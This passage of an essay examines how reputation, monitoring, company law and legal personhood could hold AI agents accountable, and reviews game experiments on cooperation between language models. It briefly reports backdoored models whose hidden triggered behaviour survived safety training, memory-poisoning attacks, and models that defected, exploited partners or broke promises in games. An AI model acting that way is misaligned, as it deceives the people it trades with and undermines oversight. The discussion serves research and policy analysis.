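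Hu and colleagues reply that a firm's reputation ultimately rests on human bodies, because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. But if a firm's reputation works because someone profits from its name, the same should hold for an agent with an owner, even if the owner changes the model every month. Their argument then applies fully only to agents whose owner is missing, can't be reached or doesn't care about future business.

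The comparison with firms also raises a concern, because a firm's name can be sold without its customers knowing. Steven Tadelis modelled a market with such hidden sales in *What's in a Name?* (1999) and proved that it can never reach a state in which only good firms buy good names. A bad firm also gains from a good name, since customers will pay it more until they find out. An agent's owner can sell its name by handing over a password, and the buyer can replace the agent behind it the same day. A firm would struggle to change its whole staff that quickly without anyone noticing.

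### Punishment without suffering

According to Hu and colleagues, none of the four usual justifications for punishment works for an AI agent. An agent with fixed weights has no lasting fear of punishment, it can't suffer for what it did, its owner can replace it seconds after it is removed, and it doesn't reform through experience.

The museum needs cheating to be unprofitable for whoever decides whether its seller cheats, but it doesn't need the seller itself to suffer or reform. In most cases the decision-maker is the agent's owner, who loses income when customers leave and can respond by changing the agent's instructions or buying a better model. The agent's conduct can therefore improve after a sanction even if the agent learns nothing from it.

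Hu and colleagues accept that this works when an operator is identifiable. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents, because the person at the far end of the chain may take the blame for something they could neither understand nor control. It fails completely if nobody is in charge, and they cite agents on blockchains that already control their own wallets. They forecast that more and more agents will fall into these two groups.

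Even an agent without an owner needs computing power and a way to pay for it. If a host closes its account or a payment company freezes its funds, this affects every copy that depends on that account or those funds, so the agent can't always escape by starting another copy. The threat of a cut-off can also deter theft. If the model's instructions include a warning that theft will close the account, the model can consider this when it plans, and the host can repeat the warning at the start of each session. A cut-off works less well if the agent can move to another host or hold digital currency that nobody can freeze.

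Deposits avoid some of these difficulties. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they object that this is economic regulation rather than reputation, and that it leaves the agent as changeable as before. These objections may not matter to a buyer whose money is safe.

### A record shared by every copy

Copying can also make a record more informative. A human translator might complete thirty jobs a year, while copies of one version of an agent could complete three thousand in a day. If the jobs are independent and none fail, the translator's true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 10 percent, while the agent's is probably below 0.1 percent. This evidence can also apply to a new copy that has never worked before, if it has the same model, instructions and tools.

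This supports tying an agent's reputation to its configuration instead of its name. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose "model deployment cards", regular public reports from AI companies on how their models behave in use, including how honest the models are with users and how often they cheat. They also suggest an "agent bill of materials", which would list the models behind an agent, its provider and the tests the agent has been through.

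A large sample helps less if the jobs are not independent. Copies share the same weaknesses, so three thousand easy translations may reveal nothing about a phrase that makes every copy fail. Some failures may be deliberate. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and later safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A seller could also complete thousands of tiny jobs honestly in a few hours to win one large order. For routine work, a version's record may well be better evidence than one person's history, but it is much weaker protection against someone looking for a case where that version fails.

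### Checks before and during the work

Hu and colleagues want to replace ratings with controls that act before or during the work. "Agents should not be trusted—they should be watched", they write. They propose a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its configuration, so that any change to the configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. A monitor would continuously compare the agent's actions with a declared description of what it may do. If the agent departed from that description, software would restrict, isolate or stop it.

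Monitoring could prevent some of the worst outcomes for the museum. If the seller had the website password and tried to open the visitor database instead of the audio guide, a monitor could block the attempt, whereas a bad review would come only after the visitors' details had leaked.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how small a change should trigger a reset. Memory is a hard case because they count it as part of the configuration, but an agent that keeps notes changes its memory with every job. A strict rule would wipe out the agent's reputation each time, while a rule that ignored memory would miss an attack that planted false instructions there. Resetting a configuration's reputation also assumes that it had one worth keeping, so the proposal still relies on reputation, but attaches it to the configuration instead of the name.

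These controls don't replace a judgement of quality. A monitor can check that the seller opened only the permitted files, but a dull translation that leaves out the jokes would still pass. If five sellers pass the checks, the museum still needs a reason to choose among them, and past customers' experience is an obvious one. Stopping an agent doesn't return money that is already gone. Someone also has to choose the company that runs the monitor, probably by looking at its record.

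Monitoring also reduces privacy. Hu and colleagues answer that agents have no relevant privacy interests, and that the monitor would check the agent's compliance, not the content of people's dealings. But the monitor might have to read the museum's files to tell whether the agent was misusing them.

### What agents lack by nature and what they lack by design

Hu and colleagues treat all four features as inherent to language model agents, but this is truer of copying than of the other three.

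| What agents lack | Reason | What could supply or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A name that is costly to abandon | Present design | Registration, entry fees or deposits |
| Visible changes of model or instructions | Present design | Attestation and public version records |
| Memory that the owner can't secretly edit | Present design | A log that someone else keeps |
| Lasting learning from consequences | Present design | Models that keep learning in use |
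| A steady character | Partly design | Better training, limits on drift and monitoring |
| Protection from being copied or restored to an earlier state | Nature of software | Control over who can access the files |
| A body that others can recognise or confine | Nature of software | A responsible owner or forfeitable property |

Some of these remedies would make others harder. Hu and colleagues point out that a model that kept learning might remember its punishment, but its behaviour would also keep changing, so its older record would become less useful. They also cite a proof that any behaviour an underlying model has some chance of producing can be triggered by some prompt. Training can make such behaviour rare without removing it, so design can only partly ensure a steady character.

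Copying is the hardest to prevent by design, because anyone who has all of an agent's files can run it twice. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want identifiers that record an agent's descent through every fork, clone and merger and link it to a responsible person. Such a record could show which copy accepted the museum's order and who is responsible for it, though an unregistered copy could still run somewhere else.

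## What the law lets AI agents own, sign and answer for

A record linking an agent to a responsible person helps the museum only if the law makes that person answer for what the agent did. The law generally does this for contracts. It treats an AI agent as something people use, and no country appears to treat one as a legal person, meaning a party that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.

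The apparent exceptions are weak. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government of Albania "claimed to have appointed" an AI agent as minister for public procurement. A job title doesn't let software own anything, however. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a future status of "electronic persons" for some robots, but the European Union never made this law.

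### Contracts made by software

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or looked at the terms. The contract binds the people or companies using the programs. If the museum's agent accepts the translation seller's terms, the museum owes the $200, even though nobody there has seen the order.

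In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own legislation. Under the Model Law, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a program's action counts as the action of whoever used the program to take it, even if the result surprises them. But the other side cannot rely on an action if the user had no reason to expect it and the other side should have realised this. Under those conditions, a seller could not hold a museum to its agent's offer of $20,000 for a $200 job.

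Courts have already had to decide what the user of a program knew. In 2017 a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that the exchange had no right to reverse the deals. The judges considered what the winning side's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake. This test suits a program that follows fixed pricing rules. A language model can accept prices that nobody specified in advance, so a court would have to look instead at the agent's instructions and at what its owner learned later.

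In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

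Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. A contract binds the museum even if no one was careless, but a stranger harmed by an agent usually has to prove that some person was at fault. An owner who could not have foreseen the harm may therefore pay nothing. Leibo and colleagues point out that the owner could then keep the profits from using the agent while other people bear the risk.

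### Control of a wallet and title to the money

An AI agent can spend whatever is in a digital wallet if it holds the wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises payments. Leibo and colleagues see no technical obstacle to an AI system trading shares through bank accounts it controls. But controlling money is different from having title to it, which is the legal right to the money.

Suppose the translation agent controls a wallet containing $5,000. Legally, the money belongs to the agent's owner. The owner can take it back, the owner's creditors can claim it, and if a thief copies the wallet's key, the owner can sue. The agent may offer the $5,000 as a guarantee of good work, but a bank could have a better claim to it than the museum.

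A person can also have legal title to money without controlling it. If the owner dies, the heirs inherit the $5,000 but cannot spend it without the key, and the agent may keep using it to pay for its own computing. A court can order a person to hand over a key and punish a refusal, or order a company that issues a digital currency to freeze the funds. Neither order works if the agent has no owner and keeps its money in a currency that no company can freeze, so the museum could win its case and collect nothing.

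A deposit in a smart contract avoids part of this problem because the program pays out regardless of who has legal title. But it pays out only for events written into its code, and resolving a dispute about anything else still requires a party under a court's jurisdiction.

### Laws against AI personhood

At least three US states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Under Idaho's 2022 law, artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood" (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023). Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the law largely to opposition to legal rights for animals and nature. The law's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

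Utah followed with Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids any governmental entity to grant legal personhood to artificial intelligence or recognise it as a legal person. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or another kind of person, such as a company, so the ban covers duties as well as rights. A Utah court apparently could not order an AI agent to pay a debt as a party in its own right, even if that were the only way to compensate a victim.

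In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. As background, Tennessee House Republicans describe companies naming AI systems as chief executives and candidates trying to run chatbots for public office in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

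Published counts of these laws differ. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises the bans as premature and too categorical, counts North Dakota among the states that have enacted one. But Liebman found that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for a ban in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) suggests it did not become law. Ohio has considered a bill that, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*, would also deny AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners.

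These laws would not necessarily stop an AI agent from running a company, because the company would be the legal person. Tennessee itself lets decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that govern themselves through voting software, register as legal entities. Idaho's position on new kinds of entity is less clear, because its law protects the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human, but Arbel and colleagues cite work by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern arguing that software can already control some other legal entities through private agreements.

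### What a company adds

Suppose two friends run the translation business and keep its $5,000 in their own names. The museum sees that the business has money and pays in advance. One of the friends then defaults on a $50,000 personal loan, and the lender tries to collect from the business's cash. If a company owned the $5,000 instead, the lender could take the friend's shares but not the company's cash, so the company's customers and suppliers would have first claim on it.

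In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that the most important thing company law provides is protection of a company's assets from its owners' personal creditors, because people could hardly create this protection by contract. Ten owners with ten personal creditors each would need a hundred waivers, and another every time an owner took out a personal loan. Limited liability works in the other direction, protecting the owners' personal assets from the company's creditors. A company could negotiate limited liability with each lender, but not with a stranger it injures by accident.

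Separate assets make large-scale dealing easier because a customer only has to check one set of accounts and can ignore the shareholders' private debts. The company also outlives the people in it, so it can sign a twenty-year lease or honour a guarantee after its founder has died. The museum would be dealing with the same legal party even if every employee had changed since its last order, or if the employees were AI agents and their owner had replaced every model.

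### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues build on this idea by proposing the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. The A-corp is meant to provide two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each of an agent's acts to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that penalties reach the entity that chose to misbehave.

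One argument that thin identity is insufficient compares AI agents to employees, whom the law holds responsible for violence along with their employers. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the shop may have had no way of knowing it would happen, but the assistant could have chosen not to attack. Similarly, an owner can instruct an agent carefully and still be unable to predict or watch everything it does.

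An A-corp would work as follows:

1. A person registers the company, discloses who owns it and gives an AI agent its master key. With this key the agent can do anything that the company may lawfully do.
2. The agent issues tokens, which are digital permissions with limits, to other agents. One copy might be allowed to inspect a network but not change it, and another to spend up to $100.
3. Anyone dealing with the company checks the agent's signature and permissions against a public register, which takes a fraction of a second. A purchase above the agent's limit fails, like a card payment above the credit limit.
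4. Every act with a valid signature counts as the company's own. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability because an employee went beyond the job, but an A-corp could not use that defence.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the tokens back to the master key and from there to the human owner.

The museum would no longer need to work out which copy of the translation agent took its order, because the company would owe the translation even if the owner copied the agent after payment or restored it to its state from the previous evening. A change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record, so nobody could secretly buy a company and trade on its good name. But the owner could still secretly install a cheaper model, and a thief with the master key could sign contracts in the company's name.

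### Companies too poor to pay

Under limited liability, the museum can recover no more from the company than the company owns. If an A-corp with $500 leaks the museum's visitor records and causes $50,000 of damage, the owner loses the $500 and the museum bears most of the rest. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability because it would encourage people to use A-corps.

They reply that limited liability has exceptions. Courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners personally pay a company's debts if the owners put too little money into it, mixed its money with their own or used it to commit fraud. Owners also remain liable for harm they ordered or negligently caused. If these rules proved too lenient, legislators could remove the limit altogether.

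*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) suggests how weak the exception to limited liability for underfunded companies can be. A man run down by a taxi in New York sued the fleet's owner, who had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that each company's lack of money was not enough to make the owner pay personally.

An owner of AI agents could copy this arrangement by giving each agent its own A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company, and the trouble of running so many, to discourage this. That may be true for honest businesses, but these obstacles would do little to stop somebody who could set up a company with $500 and use it to steal $10,000. The scheme therefore probably needs a minimum deposit or compulsory insurance, and either would make entry harder for owners with little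 money.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, builds such a guarantee into a system with three levels of registration:

- **Basic registration** gives an agent a unique identifier, so that courts and regulators can tell which agent they are dealing with.
- **Standard registration** creates a new kind of legal object with defined attributes. It brings legal protections as a reward for registering.
- **Full registration** requires a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay if the agent does not, which a smart contract holds. It also requires a Ricardian contract, an agreement that both people and programs can read, for settling disputes.

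A surety that might have to pay $10,000 has good reason to investigate the agent first and charge more for a risky one. Werbach also expects registration to produce the information insurers need, and thinks the resulting market could sustain itself without the government forcing anyone to join.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. The museum can refuse to buy from an unregistered seller, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check the register. People who buy illegal goods want no record, and some legitimate businesses would rather not ask questions. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to use a registered A-corp for significant public-facing acts and require businesses to check that they do, perhaps by making businesses that don't check share the liability. They would also keep the register off the blockchain, which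 Werbach wants to use, because the system is meant to ensure that owners are known and the state can reach them.

For accidents and crime, where the victim doesn't choose whom to deal with, the stronger argument is for compulsory registration. For a $200 translation, a voluntary register might be enough if the bond would cover the loss.

### Would property sort agents by their goals?

A register can provide thin identity, but it can't show which agents share a goal. Arbel and colleagues argue that nobody would have to work this out, because agents would sort themselves by goal once companies controlled the resources the agents need.

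Every agent needs computing power, and usually money, to achieve anything, so an agent with the master key risks a lot by giving wide powers to an agent with different aims. In one example, a Claude instance told to book a flight to Istanbul controls an A-corp, and another, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks to join. The Istanbul instance might at first let it only research taxis to the airport, then extend its permissions if it cooperated. The Copenhagen instance might accept because it could do nothing without a company.

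Copies of one model might share a company or form rival ones, depending on what each copy wants. They can safely share the key to the company's money if each wants users to get help, no matter who provides it, but not if each wants to be the one helping, because each would then want the money for itself.

Some agents will misjudge whom to trust. According to Arbel and colleagues, their companies, called A-corps, will then waste money on conflicting projects and go bankrupt, while A-corps with compatible managers survive. In the end, each A-corp would behave like a single agent, and a fine would affect every manager that had a say in the misconduct.

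This argument rests on incentives and the behaviour of human firms, and Arbel and colleagues report no test of it. They built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties, but a model that responds to penalties may still be bad at choosing partners that share its goals.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents have stable goals by which they could be sorted. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose as if they had consistent preferences, but also later researchers who dispute whether those preferences are stable or easy to steer. An agent whose aims change with the wording of a task would be bad at predicting its own conduct, let alone a partner's.

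Bankruptcy would remove some badly matched companies, but only for being insolvent, not for breaking the law, so an A-corp that defrauds its customers and rarely gets caught would survive. Hadfield and Koh describe a more worrying model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish normal machines from ones that multiply faster, the fast multipliers take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model leaves out courts and registers, which might prevent this, but it shows that competition among machines can favour goals of no use to people.

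A further difficulty is that the A-corp's money ultimately belongs to a person. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner who disagreed with the AI managers could take it all out as dividends and close the company. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead let successful agents spend some of the profits on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, a fine mainly hurts the owner. It would still influence an agent that needed the company's money to finish its task, but it would have much less effect on an agent with private aims that the owner would never fund.

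Some readers object that this treats software as if it were human, much as Hu and colleagues objected to punishing agents that can't suffer. Arbel and colleagues answer that their claims are only about behaviour, and that even bacteria move towards food and away from poison. The answer is sound, but it means the case for A-corps rests entirely on how agents behave, which makes the missing evidence more important. Researchers could test the sorting claim by giving agents with known and conflicting goals a shared budget and the power to grant permissions, then checking whether those with compatible goals ended up in control.

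### Personhood in parts

An A-corp must have a human owner, so it offers little help with ownerless agents. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies and then harms someone. They would let courts treat the agent itself as the defendant.

The law could make an AI agent a legal person without giving it the rights of a human being. Liebman explains that, on the most common legal theory, a person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. A rival theory treats personhood as a bundle of particular rights and duties, and Leibo and colleagues argue that societies can split the bundle to suit the problem. An agent might be able to make contracts and pay fines but not vote. Property law already splits rights this way, so a farmer can have the right to use a field but not to sell it.

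Some proposals to make AI agents themselves liable use the arrest of ships as their main precedent. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. Maritime law therefore allows a claim against the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe the ship is conscious. If nobody comes forward to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay the victim.

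A court can hold a ship in harbour, but if it seizes one copy of a program, any other copies can keep running. Leibo and colleagues suggest instead that a court could take away the agent's registered title, which would be its right to operate in the economy. Copying the agent's files would not copy the title, which would exist only in the register. The researchers compare losing the title to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. The penalty depends on hosts, payment companies and other agents refusing to deal with any agent without a title, and it does not by itself compensate the victim.

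One proposal for agents with a known owner borrows from Roman law. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and was liable for the resulting debts only up to its value. A modern version would require registered capital or insurance for each agent. The scheme has the same weakness as limited liability if owners can choose how small the fund is.

Leibo and colleagues also describe a form of registration that accepts an agent only if another party agrees to supervise it. If the agent then caused harm, its supervisor could lose some of its capacity or face closer monitoring, and other agents in the same organisation could go on probation. These penalties would give agents a reason to watch one another, but they would also punish some that could not have prevented the harm, which may make honest agents reluctant to supervise anyone.

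A simpler rule would require every agent to have a living human or a company responsible for it. Leibo and colleagues think this will often fail, because owners die, disappear or hide behind anonymous companies. Regular checks could catch many of these cases. For instance, a host could be required to confirm each year that the owner still exists and accepts responsibility. Personhood would then be a last resort for agents that still had no responsible owner. Some scholars see another advantage in personhood, arguing that AI systems with property would be safer because they would have something to lose.

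### Who takes the blame

Critics fear that legal personhood for AI systems would obscure human responsibility and help people avoid it. In *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (Oklahoma House of Representatives, 2026), the sponsor of the state's proposed ban on AI personhood said it would prevent the use of AI "to claim legal standing or avoid accountability".

Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp would make human responsibility easier to establish, since every signed act could be traced to a named owner. This is a strong answer where victims currently have nobody to sue, but a weaker one where a solvent business already has to pay. If Air Canada's chatbot had belonged to an A-corp with C$300 in its account, the airline could have told Moffatt to sue the A-corp, and he might have had to persuade the tribunal that the airline should cover the rest of his claim.

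Legislators could close this gap by holding the business that uses an A-corp liable whenever the A-corp is. But businesses would then gain much less from limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues are counting on to persuade people to register.

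## Experiments on cooperation between language models

Fines, contracts and registers can restrain AI agents only if the agents' underlying models respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts. Researchers have mostly tested this by having language models play small games for points.

In GovSim (2024), an early experiment, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had agents share a simulated resource such as a fishery. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents tended to overfish and quickly depleted the stock. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller models did this consistently. Several later experiments found that models with stronger reasoning did worse.

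### Reasoning and selfishness

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a four-player public goods game. Each player either keeps its money or puts it into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among the four. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar it contributes, so each gains by keeping its money, but all four end up with more if everyone contributes than if no one does.

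OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, but in only 33 percent when it had to work through fifteen steps of reasoning first. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed in 20 of 100. The effect varied between companies. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed 100 times and its reasoning version only twice, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 99 times without reasoning and 93 times with it.

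Over ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues added the option of joining a group whose members could pay to reward or fine one another, an arrangement that resembles Ostrom's pastures. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds, and each copy chose in every round whether to join. Fining another member used one token and took three from the target. Llama 3.3 70B, a model without built-in reasoning, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as people in an earlier version of the experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

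One exception was the reasoning model o3-mini at its medium setting, which always joined the group with fines and never contributed a quarter or less of its tokens, though it gave only about 11. Two of the other results for reasoning models come from a single run each. All the models used rewards more than fines, whereas people had done the reverse. A group that seldom fines anyone may do well when its members cooperate but have little defence against a determined cheat.

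### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models defected in one-off games whether or not they reasoned first, so reasoning is only part of the explanation for defection. It then tested what would make the models cooperate by keeping the models and games the same and changing only the rules around them.

The six contestants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They made more than 50,000 decisions in five games. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and left out the games' names, so that a model could not simply recall a famous strategy. Four of the games were social dilemmas:

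- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets nothing.
- **Public goods game.** Three players can contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is split equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the lower price counts for both, but the cheaper seller gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Both do well at $5, yet each gains by going slightly below the other, until both reach $2.
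- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

The fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a check and does not count towards the average scores. In a stag hunt, a player who expects the others to cooperate does best by cooperating too, so players need reassurance that the others will cooperate but have no temptation to cheat.

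A score of 0 means that the players earned as much as they would have if everyone had defected, and a score of 1 means that they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The average score without any mechanism was 0.072. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o had cooperated in 95 of 100 trials. The two studies used different payoffs and wording, so some of the apparent decline in cooperation since the early experiments may come from what researchers told the models to do.

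Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players met again and saw each other's last three moves. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, well above the 50 percent at which cooperation becomes possible with these prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Under reputation, each player met a new partner every round and saw that partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, players also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and how those partners' own partners had.

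Under mediation, players can let a third party choose their moves by a rule everyone knows in advance. For example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player that delegates alone. Suppose the museum's agent and the translation agent can use such a mediator, with the payoffs used earlier. If the translation agent delegates, the museum's agent gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. If the translation agent stays out, the mediator defects for the museum's agent, which is the best reply to either move. Delegating is therefore never worse than deciding alone. The rule resembles Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with a copy of itself, but here neither agent has to read the other's code, although both have to trust whoever runs the mediator.

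Under contracting, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did. Each model designed a mediator or contract, all the models voted on the designs, and a winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

The table gives the average scores, along with separate scores for each game calculated from the average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
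|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracting did best on average, largely because it remained effective in the three-player public goods game, where the other mechanisms did poorly. The ranking of the other mechanisms is less certain. For example, repetition beat every other mechanism in the trust game, so a different choice of games could have moved it above mediation.

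One good proposal was often enough to get everyone cooperating. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection for every player, whatever the others did. But contracts did not always divide the gains fairly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than full cooperation alone would have given it, because other models had agreed to pay it. Claude averaged 0.557, and in the public goods game it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, though its results there varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a trait that could cost owners money when an agent spends on their behalf.

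### What happens when successful models spread

Owners are likely to switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population that started with equal shares of the six models. Over a thousand steps, they increased the share of the models that earned more against the current population.

Without a mechanism, this process drove out GPT-4o, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With a mechanism, the score rose to 0.992 under repetition, 1.000 under mediation and 0.999 under contracting, as models that used these mechanisms poorly became less common. The method needs fixed match-ups between models, so it gave no result for reputation, where partners change every round.

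These near-perfect scores are encouraging because they don't depend on owners choosing kind agents. But the simulation could only choose among six existing models, none of them built to exploit the contracts or mediators in use. A real market would also reward people who built new agents to do that.

### Why reputation lagged

Reputation scored poorly even though the proof described earlier shows that all four mechanisms, including reputation, can sustain cooperation. The proof does not guarantee that the players will reach it.

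The proof is also weaker for the simpler record. Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can rest on threats that players would actually want to carry out when they have a complete version of the fuller record, but only on threats that might be bluffs when they have the simple one. Suppose the museum's agent refuses to pay a known cheat. The simple record shows that the museum's agent defected but not that its partner deserved it, so the next seller may punish the museum's agent in turn. An agent that foresees this has a reason not to punish cheats.

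The models nonetheless did worse with the fuller record. Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a record of past moves, agents have to interpret what they see, and the models had no agreed way to do this. Under reputation, an AI judge found uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of the models' explanations, more than under any other mechanism. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, the models tended to cooperate more when given shorter histories.

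The models' treatment of good records may have mattered even more. They punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so an agent had little to gain from building a good record.

Records worked well when players had no temptation to cheat. In the stag hunt, players averaged 4.96 of the 5 points available for full cooperation with the simple record, and 4.33 with contracting, which GPT-4o and the Qwen model struggled to use.

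Ren and colleagues got much better results from reputation with a system called RepuNet. They gave twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini a mix of selfish and public-spirited characters. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and of itself, with a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents, and it decided whether to stay in contact with it.

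In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated 93 percent of the time with this system and 9 percent without it. In an investment game, the rates were 98 and 17 percent. Removing gossip made little difference, but removing the assessments while keeping gossip cut cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to 46 percent. About 90 percent of the gossip was positive, so it resembled Airbnb reviews more than the warnings in the Geniza letters.

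Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. RepuNet's agents wrote down a judgement of each partner, whereas CoopEval's had to work one out from a list of moves. RepuNet's agents could also drop a partner that cheated and deal with someone else, as the Maghribi traders did. CoopEval assigned partners at random, so an agent that met a cheat could protect itself only by defecting, which damaged its own record. The RepuNet experiments never removed partner choice on its own, so its share of the effect is unknown. They also began with some public-spirited agents, and the main ones used an older, smaller model.

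Tewolde cautions that his team tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that other versions could rank differently. RepuNet's results support that caution and give reason to doubt that language models are simply bad at using reputation. However, neither experiment let an agent escape its record by changing its name.

### Contracts on a game board

In the experiments above, a player that defects does so openly and at once. Many real agreements fail later, after one side has received its benefit. Wyse and colleagues studied such failures with CT-Bench, the board game described earlier in which players need each other's coloured chips.

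Two players cross a board of sixteen squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with fourteen red chips and the other with fourteen blue, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that fails gets nothing. Players can promise to pay for each other's future moves, but these promises aren't binding without a contract.

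The players withheld promised help 32 percent of the time on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rates for individual models ranged from 1 to 94 percent. The table compares these rates with the players' combined score as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Promised help withheld | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 |
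| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 0.66 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94% | 0.52 |

Keeping promises was only part of playing well. Llama Scout broke more than half of its promises and still did better than GPT-4.1, which broke fewer than a quarter.

Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds of contract. Two were described earlier: one is turned into code, and the other is left in ordinary language for an AI judge to interpret. In the third, players promised each other a share of the points for finishing.

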